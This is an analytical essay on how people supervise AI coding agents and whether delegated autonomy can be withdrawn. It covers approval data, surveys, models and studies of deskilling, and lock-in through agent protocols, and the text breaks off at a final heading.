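People examine plans much more carefully than individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in logs that open-source developers had chosen to publish. Submitting a finished plan accounted for 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

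So some supervision has moved to before the agent changes anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers begin overseeing agents while they configure them and plan the work. In the online shop, a developer might reject a plan to fix the double charges by deleting duplicate orders, then approve a better plan and let the agent make every edit without asking. This seems a sensible use of the developer's time, but reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out.

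### Why the data can't separate the two

Claude Code's default settings pushed new users towards approving each action. Some of the increase in automatic approval may therefore come from people discovering a setting they would have wanted from the start. Salerno and colleagues also found that practitioners' scrutiny depends partly on time pressure, and being short of time is not evidence that an agent deserves more trust.

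The experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic's chart of automatic approval includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been willing to trust it from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they monitored it no more closely.

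Rapid growth also makes the overall trend hard to interpret. Suppose half of all users are new and use full automatic approval in 20% of their sessions, while the other half are experienced and use it in 40%. If every user has the same number of sessions, the average is 30%. If the number of users then doubles because only new users join, the average falls to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious.

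*SWE-chat* provides a partial check from outside the company, with almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Between February and September 2026, the share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%, but users interrupted or corrected the agent at fairly stable rates. Claude Code users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in about 46%, usually by correcting the result or reporting that it didn't work.

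That counts against the simplest version of the claim that supervision erodes, but frequent intervention didn't guarantee good results. Users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote nearly all the code or only some of it, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents wrote nearly everything, 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together, and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. People may choose different projects for each way of working, and one scanner rule flagged a third of the weaknesses. Still, counting corrections doesn't measure how many mistakes a supervisor misses.

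The two datasets also differ on the agent's own behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with the agent asking questions in only about 3% of turns. The 589 users in the Baumann study are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging software. Neither dataset is likely to represent hospitals or banks, where checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it.

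### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected a jump with each new model if capability alone determined autonomy. Another is that, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

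The smooth trend is fairly weak evidence, because people take time to adopt a new model and learn what it can do. The newsletter Latent Space also notes that the longest turns recovered from their dip when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The staff figures could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model improved and so needed less help.

Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with running time. An agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length, so a user who grants much less autonomy may just want work that succeeds more often.

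Comparisons between products are more convincing. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares nearly identical opening requests that people gave to two Perplexity products, a search tool and an agent called Computer. The agent worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session and the search tool for 33 seconds. Because the requests were so similar, the product largely determined how much the system did alone.

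Differences between groups of users also suggest that how people use agents depends on more than the model's capability. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed how people used Codex, OpenAI's agent, up to June 2026. In one week, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once, compared with only 10.7% of users inside OpenAI. Of the users inside OpenAI, 28.6% had five or more working at once at some point. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on capability, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, and they learn from colleagues who know the models well.

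The heaviest users at OpenAI had agents running for a combined 71 hours a day. Someone who spent ten hours a day supervising would have about eight and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Johnston and colleagues measured how long agents ran, not how often users approved or interrupted their work, but nobody can watch that much work as it happens. These users have to rely on good instructions, automated checks and a review at the end.

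The companies making this argument also sell agents, so they benefit if customers think they are using too little autonomy. The Decoder observes that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI promote a similar message. Even so, there is good evidence that habits and products affect autonomy, so an earlier tool stage could influence what comes later. The data provide little evidence about how much of the unused autonomy would be worth granting.

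### When the default changed

Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look risky. Auto mode began as an optional preview for Team plan customers, and on 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans.

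Many users had already stopped approving each action by then. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic thus made existing users' habit of automatic approval the default for new users. Someone who first opened Claude Code in November 2026 may never have approved routine actions one by one. This looks like path dependence, since the approval prompts produced the fatigue that Anthropic now gives as a reason for removing them. But automated checks were also improving, so a company that had never used prompts might have arrived at the same design. The change also makes later usage figures hard to compare with the February study, because an increase in automatic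 approval may now reflect the default rather than users' growing trust.

A user can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. The software also returns to manual approval by itself after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The bigger drawback of going back is probably lost output. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. If auto mode caused the whole difference, giving it up would reduce the number of pull requests they complete by a fifth.

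### Have companies taken autonomy back?

Business leaders have been more cautious than these users. In a July 2025 Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 leaders, only 6% said their companies fully trusted agents to run core processes autonomously (Fortune, 2025). Two companies that sell automation and cloud services sponsored the survey.

A more recent survey by the technology publication VentureBeat appears to show companies becoming less willing to let agents act without human approval. VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents make certain changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or were working to allow this within a year. Among companies that deploy autonomous agents, the share saying yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share that expected to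 keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

The two surveys used separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so they didn't follow the same companies over time. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Plumb gives no sample size for July. More of August's respondents had the final say over buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the figure for this group alone dropped from 88% to 61%.

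July may also have been a peak. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* puts the June figure at 66%, from VentureBeat's sample of 157. If that sample included companies without agents, the comparable figure for August is 47%. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of companies fully trusting automated tests nearly tripled between June and July, although about as many companies as before had agents that passed those tests and then failed customers. Companies are unlikely to have redesigned how they release software twice in two months, so some of the swing probably comes from differences in who answered the surveys.

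The question also counts companies that were only working towards allowing unreviewed changes. They made up 24 points of the 56% in August, and companies that already allowed such changes made up the other 32. If some companies only abandoned a plan, they became more cautious without taking any autonomy away from their agents.

Companies have reversed course more clearly in customer service. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed them the following month and admitted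 that the jobs weren't redundant. The workers' union had challenged the cuts and said that calls to the bank were increasing.

Both companies restored people to do the work rather than to check an agent. They also had advantages that other companies may lack. Customers notice bad service quickly, and many people can answer phones. The bank also reversed its decision soon enough to keep many of the same staff.

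### A ratchet or an adjustment?

Individual users of coding agents have mostly moved towards more autonomy, first by changing their settings and then through a new default. But models were improving throughout, so users had good reasons to move that way. To establish a ratchet, where autonomy is easy to increase but hard to reduce, researchers would need to find users who kept the same level of autonomy despite having good reasons to reduce it.

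In VentureBeat's July survey, companies whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed customers were the most likely to be removing people from the process. This may mean that a bad experience doesn't make companies more careful, but it is at least as likely that companies that automate the most have the most failures. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

There is therefore too little evidence to show that supervision, once loosened, tends to stay loose, though the evidence does show that some reversals are possible. A better study would follow the same users or companies before and after a serious mistake and record whether they returned to closer supervision, and for how long. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably do this with data they already have. For now, returning to closer supervision is easiest where it takes only a change of settings, and it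 will be harder where the people who used to check the work have left or lost the skill.

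## Can reliance on AI erode the skill needed to supervise it?

Suppose a developer at the online shop has let an agent write every correction for two years. Turning manual approval back on takes a moment, but the developer may no longer recognise a bad correction. The lost skill could make the agent's autonomy hard to withdraw, even though nobody decided to make it permanent.

### A model of practice and delegation

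*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a person who has many similar tasks, does some and delegates the rest to AI. The person's skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. They delegate more when AI does the tasks better than they do, and less when it does them worse.

Changes in skill and delegation reinforce each other. People who delegate more get less practice, so they fall further behind the AI and have more reason to delegate. People who practise more may overtake the AI and stop delegating.

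If a rule fixes the share of tasks a person delegates, there is only one stable outcome. Write s for the person's skill, which runs from 0 to 1, p for the share of tasks delegated, and Δ for the strength of decay relative to learning. Skill settles at

s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates a tenth of the tasks ends up with a skill of 0.82, and someone who always delegates half ends up with 0.33. These final levels are the same whether the person starts as a novice or an expert.

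If people can adjust how much they delegate, skill and delegation change together:

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here a is the AI's skill and κ is how quickly people change their habits. The person's average error is (1 − s)² and the AI's is (1 − a)², so delegation rises whenever the person's error is larger. The factors in front of the square brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

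There are now two stable outcomes. The person either has full skill and delegates nothing or has no skill and delegates everything. The starting point determines which outcome they reach.

The threshold between them is easiest to find when the person and the AI are equally skilled, because delegation then initially tends neither to rise nor to fall. Suppose both have a skill of 0.5 and Δ is 2. Practice raises skill in proportion to 0.5(1 − p), while decay lowers it in proportion to 2 × 0.5p, or p. Practice and decay balance when p is one third.

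Someone who starts by delegating 25% of tasks gains more from practice (0.375) than they lose to decay (0.25). They overtake the AI, delegate less and eventually reach full skill. Someone who starts at 40% gains 0.30 and loses 0.40, so they fall behind, delegate more and eventually lose the skill.

For any skill that the person and the AI share, the threshold is

p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Δa)

If both have a skill of 0.8, this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.6), or about 11%. High skill takes more practice to maintain because the person learns less from each task and has more to forget.

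### Why better AI makes skill loss more likely

Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 in that comparison changes both the person and the AI. The table separates the two changes by showing how much a person can delegate at the start without eventually losing the skill.

| Person's starting skill | AI's skill is 0.5 | AI's skill is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 11% |

The formula gives the 33% and 11%. The other two figures come from solving the equations numerically with κ = 3, the default in Huang and Vishnoi's charts.

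Better AI lowers the threshold in both rows. A person with a skill of 0.5 has to reach 0.8 before their own work looks better than the AI's, and they keep delegating more until then. Huang and Vishnoi prove that improving the AI never raises anyone's threshold, so a habit that was safe with an early tool can become unsafe with its successor. For example, an expert who delegates half of their tasks is below the threshold in the first column and far above it in the second.

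The person may see no warning, since delegation can improve results at first. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 lowers their average error from 0.36 to about 0.33. Without AI, the same person would eventually make no errors.

That long-run comparison depends on the generous assumption that practice eventually makes people perfect. In work where AI remains better than the best people, average results could stay better even after people lose the skill. The loss would then matter mainly for catching the AI's remaining mistakes, and the model doesn't include checking as a separate skill.

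The two extreme outcomes are also less realistic than the feedback that produces them. Many people delegate some of their work for years without drifting toward delegating everything or nothing. Huang and Vishnoi consider a version in which people also learn from the AI's output. If that learning is half as strong as decay and the AI's skill is 0.8, there are still two outcomes, but the worse one is milder because somebody who delegates everything keeps a skill of about 0.27.

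### Why cutting access may not restore skill

In *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026), people rely on a tool more when it is available and their own competence is low. The model applies to maps and calculators as well as AI. Competence c changes according to

dc/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − c) − μxc

where x is the share of steps the person leaves to the tool, and r and μ are the rates of learning and decay. The ceiling τ is the tool's transparency, meaning how much of its working a user can reconstruct. A map has high transparency because its user can learn the layout of a city from it, while satellite navigation gives directions without showing how it chose them.

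With the tool available 60% of the time, competence can settle at either 0.99 or 0.19, depending on what the person learned beforehand and how much they already rely on the tool. If availability rises above about 87%, competence can no longer stay at the higher level and collapses. Lowering availability back to 60% doesn't restore it, because competence recovers only when availability falls below about 38%.

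As a rough illustration, treat availability as the share of the working week in which staff can use an agent. If a firm went from three days a week to five and then back to three, its staff would not recover the skill they had at the start. To recover it, the firm would have to allow the agent on fewer than two days a week. In the earlier example, this would make the government less likely to succeed in withdrawing unsafe agents, because people would not regain their old abilities when the old rules came back.

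The percentages come from parameters that Krakauer chose, so a real firm shouldn't plan around them. The model also applies the transparency ceiling to everything people learn, including what they learn from steps they do themselves, but a programmer can learn from textbooks and colleagues however opaque the agent is. The transparency of a language model also depends partly on its user. Krakauer expects people's competence to grow when they reconstruct and verify the model's answers, and to shrink when they just accept them.

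### When careless delegation spreads

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) considers what happens when many people make this choice. It adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which each adopter makes an option more attractive to the next. Here the option's own value can fall as more people adopt it:

payoff = quality / effort + r × number of adopters

As more people delegate to AI without checking its work, quality falls because errors spread unnoticed and people become worse at judging the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking AI's work carefully is worth 12 to each worker. Delegating without checks is worth 10 at first, and each person who adopts it adds 0.5 to that value (r) but lowers quality by 0.2. Delegation is then worth 10 + 0.3n after n people have adopted it. Once seven have done so, it is worth 12.1, and everyone else does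 better by joining them. After 20 adopters it is worth 16, although quality has fallen from 10 to 6.

Hila calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The formula alone doesn't establish that, because the workers in the example are better off than when they checked. The harm has to fall on somebody else, such as customers who receive the worse work. Hila also suggests that quality may improve during early adoption, but under the condition given with the formula, quality falls from the start.

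The argument is most plausible where people have to keep up with colleagues or competitors. A developer who spends an hour checking each correction may look slow beside others who don't, even if the checks are worth the time to the firm. Hila expects that audits and disclosure rules could change this, and that some people will keep checking because they value accuracy or understanding. There is no data yet to support any of this.

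### Do experienced people lose their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on their screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Whether the AI was used then depended on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

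The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

AI may not have been the only cause of the decline. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended a screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. The decline was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, so part of it may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre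 Spain (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Nor did the endoscopists find fewer advanced adenomas, though these were rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI. Whether they lost skill or attention matters when AI is withdrawn, because attention could recover within days, while relearning a skill may take months.

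A newer trial in Norway fits the more hopeful explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Everyone went through these stages in the same order, so the trial wasn't randomised. It measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

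| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any harm may fade once AI use stops. But the Norwegian results are also compatible with some lasting loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

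*Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that unused skills decay is much stronger. Krakauer cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. Krakauer's fit to those data suggests that half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical skills. These figures are for people who stopped practising completely. A developer who still writes a few corrections a week should lose less, though how much less is unknown.

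### Do beginners fail to acquire it?

A person can also lack a skill because they never learned it. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, an expert whose skill has fallen to 0.4 and a beginner who has reached 0.4 have the same future if they delegate equally. In practice, the former expert may relearn the skill much faster than the beginner learns it. A firm could therefore recover from a period of heavy delegation while it still employs people who learned the work without AI, but find recovery much harder once they retire.

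Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested learning directly in a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is close to what a supervisor of coding agents does. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

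Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts or code generally scored well, while those who had it write or fix everything scored badly. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign these approaches at random, so people who wanted to understand the library may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The trial also measured learning over only about an hour, and the programmers who used AI might have caught up during a month of work with the library.

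Evidence from medical training is more favourable to AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with and without AI, and the AI-trained group did better. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, too few to tell whether the difference came from the training or from the individuals.

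In Norway, the inexperienced endoscopists also had a higher detection rate after losing AI than before they had it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they might have improved over those months anyway. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final stage.

The difference between the programmers and the endoscopists may come from what the AI leaves people to do. An endoscopist still has to steer the camera and judge each area the AI marks, so using it involves practice and feedback. A programmer can paste in a working answer without understanding it. An agent that completes the whole task leaves people even less to practise.

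### Could people supervise without the old skill?

Supervising may require different skills from doing. The owner of the online shop can confirm that each customer now pays once, even if the owner couldn't have written the fix. But the owner might miss a fix that corrects today's charges but breaks next month's refunds, and someone who can read the code is more likely to catch it. Losing the old skill is therefore most dangerous where results are hard to test and the supervisor has to judge how the agent reached them.

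Supervision can also give developers a kind of practice if they read each correction and work out why it is right. They get none from clicking "approve" without reading, and the high approval rates among coding-agent users suggest that many reviews are done this way.

Another reply is that employers can require people to practise. Evidence from aviation supports this. Krakauer cites research in which airline pilots' manual flying depended much more on how recently they had flown by hand than on their total experience. How much practice people need depends on how quickly skill decays. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who wants to maintain a skill of 0.8 has to do 89% of the tasks themselves if skill decays quickly (Δ = 2), which leaves little reason to have an agent. If skill decays slowly (Δ = 0.1), doing 29% of the tasks is enough.

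Practicing without AI on some days may not be enough either. After AI was introduced, the Polish endoscopists still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, yet their unassisted detection rate fell. If AI caused the decline, they would have needed more practice, or a different kind, to prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

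An employer could instead make people more reluctant to delegate, for example by asking them to attempt a task before they open the agent. Huang and Vishnoi model this reluctance as a penalty that people add to the AI's error. An AI with a skill of 0.8 has an error of 0.04. A penalty of 0.21 raises that to 0.25, so people treat the AI as if its skill were only 0.5. For someone who also has a skill of 0.8, the safe starting share of delegation rises from 11% to 62%. The measure works only if people stay that reluctant throughout, even when a deadline is close.

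AI may also help people check AI, which could more than make up for the skill they lose. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one correction in 100. If a skilled developer catches half of those errors, one correction in 200 still contains a serious error. If the developer can no longer catch any but a second AI system catches 90%, the rate falls to one in 1,000.

This depends on the checker catching the errors that matter most. An agent and a checker built on the same model may miss the same errors, and the shop then needs a capable person to catch them. Good checking also makes the agent's work more reliable, which gives people more reason to delegate, both in Huang and Vishnoi's model and in ordinary experience. A firm could become safer on average but less able to cope when the checker fails.

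### What nobody has measured

No study has estimated the decay strength Δ for people who work with AI agents. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate it from repeated tasks, but their worked example uses invented data. Researchers also don't know how fast people adjust their delegation, or whether a threshold separates two stable outcomes. Krakauer rates the evidence for two outcomes as indirect and notes that no study has measured the main quantities together.

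*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can test what people are able to do without AI, but only on a small scale, while usage records cover huge numbers of people without showing what they have learned. The experiments described here tested how well people did or understood the work themselves, but not how well they caught an agent's mistakes.

A company with many developers could fill much of this gap. It could plant known errors in a random sample of an agent's corrections, record who notices them, and occasionally give developers tasks to complete alone. It could then increase some teams' access to the agent for six months before returning access to its original level. If those teams soon caught errors as well as before, skill loss would be a poor reason to fear that companies can't withdraw autonomy from that kind of work. If they recovered only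 after the company cut access well below the original level, the result would be the first direct evidence of the trap in Krakauer's model.

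## Which technical and legal choices would bind later agents?

Even if a firm's staff keep their skills, its agents can be hard to change because much of what they depend on is outside the firm. Agents reach other companies' software through shared standards, usually run on models that someone else trained, and work under laws written mostly with supervised tools in mind. Engineers and lawmakers are settling many of these matters now, while agents are still new.

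### How agents reach other software

Software has to turn a model's request, such as "refund order 1182", into an action in an online shop's payment system. Without a shared standard, developers write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and program, so five agents and 40 programs need 200 connectors. If everyone follows one protocol, an agreed format for requests and replies, each agent and each program needs only one connector, for a total of 45.

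The leading protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A program's owner runs software called an MCP server, which lets agents use the program. The agent requests a list of the server's tools, and the model picks one, such as "refund", and fills in the order number. The server makes the refund and returns the result. In the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request contains all the information needed to process it, so a company with many servers can send it to any of them.

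A server can also respond to an agent's request with a question for the user. If an agent tries to delete three files, the server can return "Delete 3 files?" instead of a result. The agent's software shows the question to the user, then repeats the original request with the answer attached. *Claude重磅升级MCP* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives two examples. The database company Supabase can ask for confirmation before destructive commands, and the code-hosting site GitHub can make the user type a repository's name before an agent deletes it.

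The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. In the process that *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes, an agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a task, which moves through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". A shop's agent could use A2A to hand a disputed payment to a bank's agent. It would receive the bank agent's answer but have no access to that agent's reasoning, memory or tools.

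Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. MCP joined in December 2025 and A2A in August 2026. The foundation had 305 member organisations by October, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The move changed MCP's ownership more than its management, since Anthropic said when it donated the protocol that the existing maintainers would keep running it. One of the lead maintainers is David Soria Parra, who first proposed MCP.

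*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that MCP's software kits had more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from over 90 million in a month a year earlier. Downloads are a poor count of users because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. But actual use has also risen. By August, ChatGPT users' agents were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless*, 2026).

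A2A is less established. *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reports that by April more than 150 organisations supported it and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had included it in their cloud services. But organisations can easily announce support without using the protocol, and Rijo counts only five of 22 AI firms using it.

### Easier to change supplier, harder to change protocol

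Before shared protocols, a firm with 40 programs had to rewrite 40 connectors to switch agents. With MCP, the new agent can use the existing servers. The firm can therefore credibly threaten to leave, which should help it bargain over price.

The protocol becomes harder to leave for the same reason, since a better one would start with no programs or agents supporting it. Agustín Huerta of the software company Globant told the trade publication IT Brew that rival companies were embracing whichever protocol had the idea first. Huerta was praising their cooperation, but this is also how an early lead becomes permanent in Arthur's model.

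Later agents would inherit, among other things, a way of granting permission. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires MCP servers that restrict access to follow rules from OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. Typically, a person grants an app limited access, and the app then presents a digital token as proof. This suits an assistant working for one person better than it suits an agent that runs for months, passes work to other agents and is still running after the employee who authorised it has left.

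The A2A protocol has no standard place to identify the person asking a question. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how this affected Eon, a cloud data company that put three of its agents behind the protocol. At Eon, what counts as an "active customer" can depend on the asker's team and region, so its engineers put the person's identity into a field meant for grouping messages into a conversation. This works because Eon runs the agents on both sides, but two companies that had never dealt with each other would have no reason to read the field the same way. Eon would choose A2A again, and its engineers have asked for a dedicated identity field. If many companies invent their own workarounds first, the official solution will have to accommodate them.

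The tool stage has left its clearest mark on approval. The first Model Context Protocol specification (2024) required developers to obtain a user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and later versions have kept that wording. Yet Claude Code now runs most actions after an automated check, without asking anyone. Treating the user's choice of setting as consent to everything that follows would reconcile the two, but it stretches the wording a good deal. The rule has bound agents very little because a server cannot verify whether a person agreed to a request.

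The newer prompts are harder to turn off, because the program's owner decides where they appear. If a developer has turned off every approval in a coding agent, GitHub may still ask them to type the repository's name. But GitHub can't tell whether a person or another program typed it.

Neither protocol is fully locked in. MCP's July revision removed the method agents and servers had used to open a connection, and developers who had built on an experimental feature for long-running tasks had to rewrite their work. A2A's version 1.0, frozen in March, was just as disruptive. Ghumare writes in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong in its details.

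But these revisions mostly changed how messages are sent. On permissions, MCP's maintainers kept their earlier approach and aligned the protocol more closely with OAuth. They have also promised at least 12 months' notice before removing a feature, which protects everyone who builds on MCP but slows later corrections.

### What a firm would have to rebuild

A protocol carries requests between an agent and other software, but not what a firm has built around the agent. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of lock-in. In system lock-in, a firm's software is tied to a platform. In infrastructure lock-in, its computing is tied to a provider. In software production lock-in, which is newer, its ability to make software depends on a particular AI model or platform. A firm with this third kind of lock-in might own all its code and be free to run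 it anywhere, but be unable to change it without one company's agent.

The paper is conceptual and measures none of these costs, and it is partly an argument for European investment in software production. The mechanism is still plausible, and companies' accounts support parts of it. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, technology managers and analysts describe why changing suppliers is difficult. A firm that changes its agent has to move or rebuild four main things.

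*Stored memory.* An agent that has worked for the shop for a year may have notes on its suppliers, its customers and past faults. Plain text is easier to move than the indexes an agent uses to search its notes or models that a firm has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own data. The software company 6sense therefore keeps such indexes and fine-tuned models to a minimum.

 

Firms write long workflow instructions that suit one model, and another model may interpret them differently. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, gives the example of a pricing agent that lowers a price after the company switches models, so the company sells 10,000 items too cheaply.

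Tests make it easier to switch models. 6sense tests each new agent in seven areas, and its product chief, Kimberly Bloomston, says this makes changing a model a routine check.

 

If the shop has 300 past refund requests with known correct answers and a new model handles them all correctly, its error rate on similar requests is probably below 1%. But a test that requires the agent to take the same steps as its predecessor can add to the problem, because it will fail a new agent that reaches the right result another way.

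Developers learn which tasks their agent does badly and how to word requests to it. Some of that knowledge is useless with a different agent, and they may need months to learn the new one's weaknesses.

Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that agents are cheap to start using, partly because suppliers subsidise them, but harder to replace later. Carlsson advises firms to negotiate the terms of leaving when they sign the contract.

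SaaStr, a publication for the business-software industry, argues the opposite, that switching costs are collapsing because agents can move a company's data and recommend alternatives. Both views can be right, because an agent may make it easy to leave an ordinary program while the firm grows more dependent on the agent, the shift that Schieferdecker describes.

### Chinese models in American companies

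On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives warned about this kind of dependence on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the foreword to a report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded its replacement at a cost of about $5 billion. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs expect that removing Chinese models would likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions.

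The companies' evidence suggests a milder dependence. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on each. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of them, but estimated that replacing one, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one.

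A model is also easier to replace than a radio on a rural mast, because nobody has to visit a site to do it. A company that holds a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it even if the developer withdraws it, unlike a model it rents. The comparison with Huawei works better for finding what to remove, because the committees found that much of the use is hard to track, and a company can't remove a model it doesn't know it has.

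The report has a political purpose. Its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, and its press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". The warning may still be right, but the estimate of six months to replace one difficult model is better evidence for it than the addiction analogy. That estimate also concerns models that mostly assist people. Replacing a model that runs an agent could take longer, because the company would have to test its actions as well as its answers.

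### Reasoning that people can read

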